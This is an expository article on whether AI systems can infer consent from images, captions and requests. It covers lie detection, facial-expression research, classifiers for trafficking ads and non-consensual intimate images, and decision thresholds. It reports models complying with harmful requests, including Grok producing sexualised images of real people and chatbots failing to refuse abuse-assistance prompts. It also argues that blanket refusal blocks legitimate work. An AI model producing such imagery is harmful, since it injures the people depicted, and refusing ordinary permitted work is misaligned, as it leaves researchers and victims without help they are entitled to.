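Researchers have tested AI models on a similar task, detecting lies. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports on 12 experiments by David Markowitz and colleagues in which a model assessed recordings of people. In one experiment, it identified 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths, because it classified most speakers as lying. Liars were therefore less than 1.1 times as likely as honest speakers to be classified as lying. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, puts the model's best accuracy at 57.7 percent, for statements about feelings towards friends.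 On interviews where people had scored over 70 percent, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers used a realistic share of liars, presumably because it misclassified so many honest people.

The model was gemini-1.5-flash, a small system from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *DeceptionX* (2026) attributes the failures of general models partly to a lack of specific training on subtle cues such as micro-expressions and vocal tremors. A specialised system might notice things that people miss, but it can learn only cues that exist. *Microexpressions* argues that felt emotions do not produce unique facial movements, so anyone who relies on such movements will get false alarms.

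### Whether faces reveal inner states

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how people show anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The studies covered adults in different cultures, infants, children and people blind from birth. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but concluded that such facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to diagnose an emotion.

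A coercion detector that relies on facial expressions will miss frightened people if fear does not reliably produce a fearful face, and will flag people who are not frightened if the same face also appears in other states. *Microexpressions* describes a small experiment in which researchers showed participants the axe scene from *The Shining* and compared what they reported feeling with how their faces moved. Both people who reported only fear made the expected movements, but only one of the 14 who reported disgust did, and none of the 11 who reported surprise.

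Psychologists disagree about how strongly emotions are connected to facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that measured complete expressions and found an average co-occurrence effect of only 0.13. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) interprets their data as showing an association larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its expected expression, based on 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expression appeared in about 22 percent of the relevant emotional episodes.

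Both sides of this dispute can be right, because a correlation of 0.31 is respectable in psychology but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, which is far too little for judging one person in one picture. If fear shows on the face about as often as the average emotion in these studies, a system that relies on fearful expressions will miss nearly four out of five frightened people.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticise much of the research on reading faces for relying on posed expressions. Two-thirds of the facial perception studies from 2000 to 2020 that they surveyed used pictures from just four sources, most of them showing posed expressions. The people in those pictures were not feeling the emotion, so the studies could measure whether viewers agreed but not whether they were right. A dataset of "willing" and "unwilling" faces could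 easily repeat this mistake, because three annotators might agree that a woman looks comfortable and all be wrong.

Dawel and colleagues also explain that the brain has two systems for moving the face, one involuntary and one deliberate. Most people can therefore smile on purpose, for example to hide anger at a boss.

Even a system that read emotion perfectly couldn't tell from it whether a person had consented. A woman can be nervous about a photograph she has agreed to, and a man filmed at home by a hidden camera can be happy because he doesn't know it's there. Visible fear is still worth taking seriously, especially if the person also refuses or is restrained. A calm face is much less informative, since the person may be unaware of the camera or hiding their distress.

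### Classifiers of suspected trafficking advertisements

Computer scientists have been trying for about a decade to detect coercion in online escort advertisements. The person in an advertisement may have written it herself, or a trafficker who keeps her earnings may have posted it. Investigators want to know which, but the datasets do not record this, so researchers train their models on substitutes.

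Some studies rely on expert opinion. *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (2016) and *Semi-Supervised Learning for Detecting Human Trafficking* (2017) both used advertisements from the classified site Backpage, a small portion of which experts labelled by hand. The later paper acknowledges that suspicious posts were more common in its data than in reality. For a larger dataset, Trafficking-10k, three experts rated more than 10,000 advertisements by how likely it was that traffickers had posted them. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023), which includes a survey of earlier studies, reports that exact duplicates in this dataset had conflicting labels. If the experts had only the advertisements to go on, the conflict must have come from their own judgement, even though identical advertisements can come from different situations.

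*Weak Supervision for Real World Graphs* (2025) uses 12 rules from domain experts instead of hand-labelling. The rules check, for example, for suspicious keywords or for signs that one advertisement offers several people. Two independent workers who advertise together for safety would match the check for several people. A model trained this way largely learns to reproduce the rules, including their mistakes.

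Other researchers group advertisements by phone number. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) takes 513,705 Backpage advertisements from 41 American cities and assigns those that share phone numbers to the same vendor. *IDTraffickers* (2023) similarly groups 87,595 advertisements under 5,244 vendors. A model that learns each vendor's writing style can help police connect advertisements, but the vendor might be a trafficker, an agency or one woman working for herself. The vendor labels are also uncertain, because *IDTraffickers* found signs that some labels belonged to the same person or group but had no ground truth to confirm this.

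*The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) extends the method to job advertisements. Its labels depend on whether a phone number appears on both labour-oriented and sex-oriented platforms, which the paper acknowledges is not direct observation of trafficking. To check the labels, human coders read 420 of the advertisements for common warning signs such as vague job descriptions and promises of high pay. If the coders agreed with the labels, that would show that two sets of warning signs overlap, but not how many of the advertisements led to trafficking.

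None of these labels came from the advertised person, so a high score on such a dataset measures agreement with experts, rules or phone records. A classifier that scores well can still be useful to the police, who can follow up a suspicious advertisement by finding the woman and talking to her, but a moderation classifier removes the advertisement without that check.

### Tests of language models on coercion

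Language models can consider a whole story, which should give them an advantage over keyword rules. Some recent research still uses such rules to label text. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) defines its "sexual coercion" category by ten text patterns, which match requests for erotic role-play, explicit stories and "nsfw" content. Many adults make such requests willingly, and a threat in ordinary language would match none of the patterns.

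Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, tested four models on 475 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. They rewrote each post to cover all four combinations of male and female victim and perpetrator, for a total of 1,900 versions. They then gave the models a questionnaire on whether the post described partner violence and whether the perpetrator intended to exert power and control.

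The models disagreed widely. When both people were women, OpenAI's GPT model found partner violence in about 15 percent of the posts and Meta's Llama 4 found it in 40 percent. Llama's figure fell to 31 percent when the same stories had a male victim and a female perpetrator, and the share of posts in which it identified an intent to control fell from 40 to 22 percent. Gemini's results for two women and for two men are identical on all ten measures, which may be a copying error, but the differences above do not depend on them.

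Nobody had labelled the posts for abuse, so the study cannot establish which model was most accurate. It shows that a model's assessment of a post can change when only the genders are changed. A moderation system with the same bias would give men less protection against coercive women, even when the messages were otherwise the same.

The apology-letter study by Chang and colleagues tested seven models in nine languages. The researchers coded whether each model wrote the letter, and whether its reply named the controlling behaviour, countered the woman's self-blame and treated the decision as hers. Native speakers with experience in gender-based violence validated the codes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese.

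These labels describe the reply, and the researchers had decided in advance that the situation was coercive. Models refused more often in every language when the boyfriend claimed to be protecting her. When he said that a former girlfriend had cheated on him, they refused no more often than when he spoke only of love. If a model's response to openly described pressure varies with such details, the model is unlikely to be dependable when the pressure is only hinted at.

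*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested models with prompts asking for help with acts such as image-based sexual abuse, tracking and harassment. In different versions, the other person had never consented, had consented in a particular situation, had explicitly withdrawn consent or had no explicit history of consent. ChatGPT 5.2 failed to refuse in 10 to 11 percent of cases for each of the first three, and in 4 percent when the history was not explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of failing to refuse was higher when the person had never consented than when the person had consented in a particular situation (1.8 percent). One would expect the opposite from a model that took consent into account. But most of these requests were harmful anyway, so a model could reasonably refuse them without considering consent. The prompts also stated the consent history, which a real system would have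 to find out.

Two other studies use written cases that involve consent. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) includes scenarios labelled "adjacent consent" and "nonconsent", but uses them to look for bias in the models' numerical judgements. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, comes closer to testing judgements about consent. He repeated an earlier experiment on how ordinary people judge consent obtained by lying, with language models in place of the participants. Each session began with no memory of the others, so he could assign versions of the story at random, as in an experiment with human subjects.

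The models reproduced a surprising pattern in human judgement, in which a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other detail, even when that detail matters more to the person deceived. Arbel found that models were better at identifying which factors people care about than at estimating how much each one matters. The study compared the models' answers with lay opinion, using stories that disclosed the lie. A model could therefore do well by predicting what most people would call consent when given all the facts, without being able to discover those facts in a recording.

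No published study appears to have used a vision or language model to judge from a photograph, video or message alone whether the depicted person consented, and then checked the answer with that person. Such a test would be hard to run ethically because researchers cannot threaten volunteers to obtain examples of coercion. They could ask volunteers to hide their reluctance in front of a camera, but this would be another deception experiment, and everyone in it would have agreed to be filmed.

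A more modest test could check whether models recognise when the evidence is insufficient. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) does this for other questions about images. In one example, a model is asked whether a woman pictured with a pink umbrella is saying goodbye to a friend before a holiday, and it replies that the image alone cannot settle this. A consent test could treat the same reply as correct for most photographs. It would also need recordings with an audible refusal, so that a model could not get full marks by always giving that reply.

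## Clues in captions, requests and relationships

The woman from the earlier example and her former partner uploaded the same photograph, but they would probably have captioned it differently. If hers reads "finally like how I look here" and his reads "look what she used to send me", a system that reads captions can treat the two uploads differently. A caption is a proxy signal, an observable feature that a system uses in place of consent, which it cannot observe. Other proxy signals include the wording of a request to an image generator, an account's history and who receives a picture.

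### Facebook's search for vengeful posts

In March 2019, Facebook announced that machine learning could find "near nude" images and videos shared without permission on Facebook and Instagram, before anyone reported them. Davis, the company's head of safety, wrote in *Detecting Non-Consensual Intimate Images and Supporting Victims* that victims often fear retribution for reporting a picture, or do not know that it is online.

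Facebook did not explain in its announcement how software could tell that permission was missing. According to VICE's *Facebook Is Launching a New Machine Learning Algorithm to Combat Revenge Porn*, a spokesperson said that the software mainly determined whether a picture contained nudity or near nudity and whether the user had shared it "in a vengeful manner". Facebook had trained it on confirmed cases of NCII to recognise language patterns and keywords. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook launches AI to find and remove ‘revenge porn’* (2019) gives the example of a lingerie photograph with derogatory or shaming text. Later that year, Solon and Ingram's *Inside Facebook's efforts to stop revenge porn before it spreads* (2019) reported another example from the company, a laughing-face emoji next to a phrase like "look at this".

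The software was therefore guessing at the poster's motive, which is an imperfect guide to consent. A man who trades his former girlfriend's pictures with strangers may bear her no ill will and describe her admiringly. A woman who posts a photograph of herself losing her bikini top to a wave might well add a laughing emoji and "look at this".

A specially trained employee reviewed each post the software flagged. If the reviewer found a violation, Facebook removed the post and usually disabled the account, and the user could appeal. In its announcement, Facebook did not mention contacting the depicted person, so the reviewer apparently had to decide from much the same material as the software. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at UCLA, told Solon and Ingram that people already struggle to determine intent, and asked why software that relies on patterns in human behaviour would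 do better.

Facebook trained the software on nude and near-nude images that its own reviewers had already flagged. This was practical, but it limited what the software could learn. Until then the company had relied largely on user reports, and a spiteful caption would have made a report more convincing. Pictures that circulated quietly, with a friendly caption or none, were less likely to enter the training data. The software would then have been best at finding the kind of case people already reported, though it might have found it sooner.

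Gizmodo asked how the tool would distinguish a lingerie photograph that someone confidently posts of herself from one that a vindictive former partner posts. Facebook replied that it had trained the tool on revenge porn, the older popular name for NCII, and gave no further details. The announcement also didn't include performance figures, such as how many flags the reviewers confirmed, how many violations the software missed, or how often it flagged people's pictures of themselves. Without such figures, nobody outside the company could estimate how much more often a laughing emoji accompanies NCII than images shared with consent.

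The nudity requirement also excluded some harmful pictures. Facebook's researchers interviewed victim support groups in eight places, from Brazil to the West Bank, and found large differences in what people consider intimate. Davis told Solon and Ingram about a woman in India who had reported a photograph of herself in a pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but someone had sent it to her family and employer to harass her. A search for near-nude images would miss that photograph, and its caption might have been polite, so the best clue was who received it.

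Even an obvious clue did not guarantee a response. A woman in Kentucky told Solon and Ingram that her harasser had posted intimate pictures of her in group chats, along with sexual insults. She said she had reported the pictures, but they were still there weeks later.

### What Meta has published since 2019

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still accepts a vengeful context as one of three signals showing a lack of consent, according to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions.

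The software that reads captions has probably improved a lot. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes newer systems that use more context, including slang, code words and regional meanings of emoji. In early tests, they caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers and cut the error rate by over 60 percent. They also reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80 percent. Meta plans to introduce such systems across its apps once they consistently outperform its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors.

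Meta gives no comparable result for NCII. Success in detecting solicitation may not carry over, because solicitation posts usually contain the offer of sex for money, but someone can share a picture without permission and never mention permission in the post.

The missing figure is not in Meta's regular statistics either. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of actions against posts that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. These averages cover many kinds of violation, so precision for NCII could be much lower or higher. They also leave out violations that Meta never found. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) counts 14.3 million removals of ordinary posts and other user content in the European Union in six months, about 12.3 million of them automated, but does not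 list NCII separately. More than seven years after the announcement, Meta does not appear to have published how well its software identifies missing consent.

### Admissions in Reddit posts

*Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online*, an academic paper from November 2025, reports performance figures for a similar task on Reddit. It covers 15 large adult-content communities where only authorised users may post. Reddit's rules require everything posted there to be consensual. The researchers first read 5,000 randomly chosen posts from one community, without the images, to learn how people wrote about sharing.

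They identified five kinds of text that suggested missing consent. Some posters asked readers to help identify a person in a picture. Others wrote that the woman did not know about the post, or that they had got into her phone. Posts also mentioned leaked material, hacking and people under 18.

These clues differ in strength. A poster who writes "She doesn't know I'm posting this" is directly denying that she agreed to the post. The poster is also admitting to breaking the site's rules and perhaps the law, and people seldom admit to things they have not done. But on an adult forum, a couple might invent this detail because readers find it exciting. A request to identify someone is weaker evidence, since the poster may have found a commercial video and want the performer's name. Performers can also use the word "leaked" to advertise their own material.

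To build a training set, the researchers converted disguised spellings to ordinary ones and searched five of the communities for keywords such as "leak", "hidden camera" and "unaware". The search produced 3,718 posts. Three annotators labelled every post, and at least two of them judged 298 posts, or 8 percent, to be non-consensual. A moderator who removed every post containing a keyword would have disagreed with the annotators on more than 90 percent of them.

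The researchers tested five classifiers on posts held back from training. Two were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained further on the labelled posts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators had labelled non-consensual, and recall is the share of non-consensual posts that the classifier found.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
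| RoBERTa, standard training | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa, contrastive training | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Accuracy is again misleading because violations are rare. Logistic regression was 95 percent accurate but missed more than half of the non-consensual posts. The comparison with GPT-4, now an old model, is weak evidence. Its reported accuracy was 75 percent, but if 8 percent of the test posts were non-consensual, its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 93 percent.

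On the same assumption, the standard RoBERTa model flagged 98 percent of the non-consensual posts and just under 3 percent of the others, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 36. But as with the trafficking advertisements, these figures measure only agreement with the annotators, because nobody asked the people in the pictures whether they had consented.

The results also depended on where the posts came from. The researchers ran both RoBERTa models on nearly 218,000 posts from the other ten communities and checked 500 of them by hand. The standard model's recall fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The contrastive model, which learns to group posts with the same label and separate those with different labels, had a recall of 0.89. The drop is probably due in part to communities using different words, and the standard model may have relied too heavily on the wording of its training posts.

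A text classifier cannot detect a violation that leaves no trace in the text. The researchers collected no images, so this classifier could not distinguish a hidden-camera picture with a one-word title from thousands of ordinary posts. The annotators labelled only posts that contained a keyword, so the training set has no examples of violations that people described in other words. The researchers also had only the titles of deleted posts, and moderators had presumably removed some of those posts for lack of consent.

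The researchers recommend using the classifier to flag posts for human moderators, who would decide whether each flag was correct. They accept more false alarms because they would rather check a harmless post than miss a harmful one. A moderator can at least look at what else the poster has written. The researchers also reported the suspicious posts to a charity and to law enforcement, which can investigate in ways a classifier can't.

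### First-person and third-person requests to Grok

A caption is optional, but someone who wants an image generator to alter a picture has to describe the change. Fontana and colleagues used these descriptions in their study of Grok. They collected about two million conversations and analysed 50,041 of them, giving the text and pictures to Qwen3.5, an open-source model.

The model classified whether the user had explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. Fontana and colleagues call this imagery non-consensual, but neither classification required evidence of what the depicted person wanted. A single annotator reviewed the 2,643 conversations the model flagged and confirmed 1,526, or 58 percent. The researchers used only one annotator at this stage to limit how many people had to see disturbing material.

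Three of the researchers separately labelled 200 conversations to check the model. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.725 on whether the user had made such a request and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. They sometimes disagreed because earlier images were missing or because they had different ideas of what counts as intimate. Against their majority verdict, the model's recall was about 0.98 on both questions.

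That recall figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model had flagged half of the conversations in the sample but only about one in 19 in the full data. A recall of 0.985 would result if the model had missed one request among the 100 sampled conversations it had not flagged. If it also missed requests in 1 percent of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full study, it would have missed several hundred. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate, but the true number of requests could be noticeably higher than 1,526.

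The split of the confirmed cases into 57 first-person and 1,469 third-person requests depends entirely on the user's wording, which can mislead in both groups. A woman might type "make her dress red" about her own photograph, or let her boyfriend make the request for her, and anyone can write "me" about a picture of somebody else. Fontana and colleagues therefore call the wording only a proxy, which cannot settle individual cases.

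For the group as a whole, the phrasing is still useful. Let a be the share of first-person requests that lacked consent, and b the share of third-person requests that did. The number of non-consensual requests is then:

57a + 1,469b

The study estimates that between 2.94 and 3.05 percent of the image conversations produced non-consensual imagery. This range assumes that b is 1 and lets a vary from 0 to 1. Errors in a have little effect because only 57 requests were in the first person. If all of those requests and a fifth of the others were consensual, the total would be about 1,175, or 2.3 percent of the conversations. A regulator who wants to know whether Grok regularly produces such imagery would reach the same conclusion at either figure.

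The choice of targets also gives independent reason to think that b is high. About 24 percent of the people users targeted were celebrities and about 5 percent were politicians. Probably few of them had privately given permission to an anonymous account on X.

Errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out in a single case. If b were 0.9, about 147 of the third-person requests would have had the depicted person's consent, but no one could tell which ones from the phrasing. A system that refused all 1,469 would be right nine times out of ten, but it would wrong, or at least frustrate, the people who made those 147 requests.

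A language model can easily make this kind of evidence sound more specific than it is. Fontana and colleagues used software built on language models to sort the confirmed conversations into types of request. One of the 12 types it generated was "Non-Consensual/Forced Change", which they dropped because it was too broad to identify a particular kind of request. The model was given only summaries of conversations in which nobody's consent was known, so the label "non-consensual" added no evidence beyond what the users had written.

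A request can also seem more innocent than it is when read in isolation. The study found that many users asked for small changes to clothing or pose, which might be harmless in other settings. The sexual effect became clear only when the request was read with the source picture and earlier messages. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards should consider the whole conversation. This would help a system identify what the user wants, but it would still have to infer the depicted person's wishes.

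### Who is in the picture and who receives it

A system could make a better guess about consent if it knew whether a picture showed a schoolteacher, a film star or someone who sells intimate photographs. In the Grok study, the model identified the depicted person's public role correctly in only 52 percent of cases. It mostly confused private individuals, content creators and people in the "other" category with one another. It was right 96 percent of the time about how many people a conversation targeted and 99.5 percent of the time about their perceived gender. A picture usually shows both of those, but finding a person's occupation often requires a web search, which the model could not perform.

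A newer assistant with a search tool would probably do better, but it would have to identify a stranger from her photograph, which she may not want either. Her occupation would also be limited evidence of consent. A woman who sells intimate pictures has consented to some people seeing some of them, but a user who asks Grok to alter one may not have her permission.

The user's relationship to the depicted person is ambiguous evidence of consent for another reason. A husband is more likely than a stranger to have his wife's permission to post a picture of her, but he is also more likely to have private pictures that he could post without it. When a user asks an AI assistant to clone "my grandfather's voice" for a birthday message, the family relationship makes a joke more plausible, but a relative planning a fraud could also have got a recording through the family.

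Patterns of contact can be more informative than a stated relationship. Solon and Ingram describe a woman in Los Angeles who noticed that an Instagram account with her own name, photograph and phone number had started to follow her. Minutes later, friends and relatives told her that it was posting nude pictures she had once shared with her boyfriend. Even without a caption, this would be suspicious, because few people would choose to have an account copy their identity and show intimate pictures of them to their family. A platform can detect this pattern, but an image generator that receives only a photograph and a request cannot.

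In its comment *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, recommends watching for sudden rises in sexualised posts about one person. Such a rise can mean that a leaked video is spreading, but it can also be advertising. In the Reddit data, some social media usernames appeared in more than 50 posts, often within a short period, and hundreds of accounts or more posted some of these usernames. The Reddit researchers interpret this as promotion, for example by people who sell subscriptions to their own pictures. The institute argues that automated systems can set priorities, but people must make the final decisions about consent.

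An account's earlier requests are another clue. The 1,526 confirmed Grok requests came from 839 users. The 170 users who made more than one accounted for 56 percent of the requests, and the nine most active made about a fifth. If one account submits photographs of ten different women and calls each of them "me", at least nine of the claims are false, however plausible each looks by itself. But a user who keeps altering pictures of the same person could be that person. And 669 of the 839 users had only one confirmed request, so most would have had no earlier request to compare.

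### When the poster leaves out the clue

All the written clues are limited because the depicted person usually did not write them. A user who lacks her consent writes the caption and the request, and can leave out anything that would count against him. An incriminating remark therefore deserves much more attention than a reassuring one, because he had a reason to leave it out, whereas he would have reason to write "she's fine with it" whether or not it was true.

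Suppose that 3 percent of posts are non-consensual, and that 20 percent of those contain an admission or an insult, compared with 0.5 percent of consensual posts. A post with such words has a likelihood ratio of 40 and about a 55 percent chance of lacking consent. A post without them has a ratio of about 0.8, which lowers the probability only from 3 percent to 2.4 percent. A system that relied on captions would miss the four fifths of violations that contain no such words.

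These proportions can change once people know what the system looks for. If half of the posters whose words would have revealed a violation stop using them, the system misses nine tenths of the violations. The remaining flags also become less reliable, because innocent people who use the same words have no reason to change. A flagged post would then have about a 38 percent chance of lacking consent.

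Posters who want to humiliate someone are the least likely to change their captions to avoid detection, because the insult is often the purpose of the post. A man who removes his former girlfriend's name and every hint that she would object also loses much of the effect he wanted. Facebook's choice to look for vengeful language therefore made sense for that kind of abuse, but someone who collects or sells intimate pictures loses nothing by writing a neutral caption.

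First-person phrasing is even easier to change. Only about 4 percent of the confirmed Grok requests used it, but users may have had little reason to pretend to be the person in the picture. If a generator accepted "me" as an attestation (a user's statement that the depicted person consented), many more people would have a reason to write it. The 57 first-person requests from early 2026 would then be a poor guide to how many such claims were true.

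## What each kind of mistake costs and where to set the threshold

Whether a platform should remove a flagged post depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A post with a 38 percent chance of lacking consent is probably consensual, but the platform might still be right to remove it. Elkan (2001) gives a similar example from banking in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it must cover the loss if the payment is fraudulent, whereas refusing a genuine payment only annoys the customer.

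### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that consent is missing, M the loss from a false permission and K the loss from a false refusal. Allowing the material is a mistake only if consent is missing, so the expected loss is p × M. Blocking it is a mistake only if the depicted person did consent, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × K. Blocking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × K, which simplifies to:

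p > K / (K + M)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false permission is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Only the ratio of M to K matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either loss.

Elkan points out that a standard classifier, which aims for the highest accuracy, implicitly uses a threshold of 50 percent. An operator who follows its classifications treats the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without realising it. Elkan recommends taking the classifier's probability estimates and working out the best decision separately. An operator can then use one model with a different threshold for each kind of request. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold can even differ from one record to the next.

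The losses must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. For consent, a sensible baseline is the situation just before the decision. M is then the harm that allowing the upload would add, and K is the loss that refusing it would cause. M may be less than the total harm of the abuse if the picture is already on other sites.

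Anyone who allows some pictures of people accepts some risk of a violation, because the system can never be certain of consent, and has to decide how much risk to accept. Some people will object to weighing these losses at all. Qin and colleagues quote the view that image-based sexual abuse is a wrong in itself, whatever harm follows, and one might conclude that no amount of inconvenience to other users could justify allowing it. But if M were infinitely larger than K, the threshold would be zero, and the system would have to block every picture of a person, including those people publish of themselves.

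### One classifier, two base rates

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that users upload 1,000,000 intimate pictures, 1 percent of them non-consensual. A classifier catches 90 percent of the non-consensual pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Consent missing | Consent given | Share lacking consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 0.1% |

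If the loss from a missed violation (M) is 20 times the loss from a false refusal (K), the share of violations among the flagged pictures is well above the 4.8 percent threshold, and the platform should remove those pictures. With each false refusal counted as 1 unit, the loss from removal is 49,500 units for the consensual pictures and 20,000 for the violations the classifier missed. The loss from removing nothing is 200,000 units. If M and K are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and the platform should not remove the flagged pictures, since the loss would be 50,500 units, compared with 10,000 for leaving everything up.

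The two policies do equal harm when a false permission is 5.5 times as bad as a false refusal, because the platform removes 5.5 consensual pictures for every violation it catches. Ratios of 10 and 50 are both above that threshold, so people who disagree about which is right can still agree on what to do.

Now suppose an image generator uses the same classifier on 1,000 requests to sexualise a photograph of another person, and in 90 percent of them the person depicted has not consented.

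| | Consent missing | Consent given | Share lacking consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 810 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Not flagged | 90 | 95 | 48.6% |

Even an unflagged request has a 48.6 percent chance of lacking consent, about ten times the threshold at the 20-to-1 ratio. The generator should therefore refuse all 1,000 requests, and the classifier does not change the decision. Refusing everything costs 100 units, whereas following the classifier costs 1,805, nearly all of it from the 90 violations it misses. At this ratio, the classifier can change a decision only when the base rate is between about 0.3 and 32 percent.

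Elkan proves a formula for converting a classifier's probabilities from one base rate to another, assuming the two populations are otherwise the same. That assumption is doubtful here because uploads and editing requests contain different clues. Still, a classifier with the same rate of false flags would have to catch about 99.5 percent of non-consensual requests before the probability that an unflagged request was non-consensual fell below the threshold, which seems very unlikely to be achievable.

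The 90 percent figure is an assumption too, though the mostly third-person requests in the Grok study by Fontana and colleagues make it plausible.

### What a false permission does to the depicted person

Researchers have documented severe harm from intimate images shared without consent. In their literature review, *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, Mento, Praticò and colleagues (2025) list anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and social withdrawal. Qin and colleagues describe an interview study with 75 victims that emphasised the "endlessness" of the abuse and the disruption to their work and lives.

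Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline recorded such effects among the people who contacted it. Mortimer reports in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* that 4,390 people phoned or emailed that year. The helpline logged 225 reports of a worsening mental health condition, 50 of suicidal thoughts and 36 of disruption at work. These counts do not show how common the effects are among victims in general, because people who seek help may be worse affected than others and may not mention every effect.

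M in the decision rule is an average, so rare but extreme outcomes can change it a lot. Suppose that 99 false permissions in 100 were only as bad as a false refusal, but the hundredth was 2,000 times as bad. The average ratio would still be about 21 to 1.

False permissions are also hard to reverse. In 2025 the Revenge Porn Helpline reported about 25,000 images for removal and got more than 94 percent of them taken down, which left up to 1,500 online. General pornography sites were the most common location, which the helpline's manager, Sophie Mortimer, interprets as a sign that images spread across several platforms and need repeated reports. Even a successful takedown does not delete copies that viewers have saved. Mortimer told Forensic Focus (*Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*) that police had returned devices to convicted offenders with the intimate images still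 on them. After a false refusal, by contrast, the user normally still has the file and can try again if the platform corrects its mistake.

The user also knows about the refusal and can complain, but the depicted person may never learn that the picture exists. The helpline received only 63 reports of shared synthetic sexual images in 2025, and Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher because most victims don't know the images exist. Similarly, women who asked for help with shared pictures often mentioned only in passing that they had not known anyone was filming them.

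Victims who do know about the abuse often don't report it. In the survey *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), 38.8 percent had reported their experience to an agency, the police or a platform, and 30.9 percent had told nobody. For every action the survey listed, more of those who tried it found it unhelpful than helpful. An operator who judges a policy by complaints will therefore hear about false refusals much more often than false permissions, and may set the threshold too high.

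### What a false refusal costs

A complaint does not always undo a false refusal, so K is small only where appeals work. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a first-person account, describes a collection of fetish-themed but not sexually explicit pictures kept on Pinterest. The platform removed five of them in March 2024. Its emails linked to the removed pictures, but each link worked only once and expired after seven days, and the pictures were so blurred that some were unrecognisable. The digital rights group EFF (2025), summarising its survey on the removal of abortion-related posts, reports that users often needed a direct connection to someone at Meta to get an account back.

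A false refusal often harms the depicted person herself. Like a false permission, it takes away some of her control over her own image. Qin and colleagues cite research that sharing intimate pictures can help people's relationships and body image, and many people earn money from it. One of their participants, early in transition, had created an account to share such pictures, mostly with other trans women.

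Sex workers can lose whole accounts as well as single pictures. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) describes how payment services and other mainstream platforms scan for accounts they associate with sex workers, and flag them even if the work is legal or the account is purely personal. Qin and colleagues cite interviews in which people who sold their own content feared losing their accounts if they asked a platform to deal with stolen pictures. Excessive blocking can therefore add to the harm from wrongly allowed pictures, because it discourages victims from reporting them.

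The best-known evidence on educators and health organisations is a survey of 159 nonprofits, content creators, sex educators and businesses by the Center for Intimacy Justice, an advocacy group. Thomas (2025) reports that 63 percent had content removed on Meta's platforms. More than a third had their Amazon accounts suspended, according to the news outlet Context. The trade publication Femtech Insider reports that respondents put each company's annual losses on Amazon alone at between $10,000 and $1 million.

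The businesses made those estimates themselves, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. The platforms were mostly policing sexual or health content rather than consent. The survey therefore gives some idea of how much a wrongful removal can cost, but not of how many a consent classifier would make.

Journalists and researchers need systems that will examine abusive material. Fontana and colleagues note that most public knowledge about sexualised images from Grok had come from news reports and audits by nonprofits. A model that refused whenever consent was doubtful could not have screened the Grok conversations for their study.

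Victims may need the same kind of help. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) presents a chatbot that collects a survivor's account and drafts a report in her chosen language for her to send to both the platform and the police. A general assistant that refused because the conversation mentioned intimate images would leave her to write the report alone without making anyone else safer.

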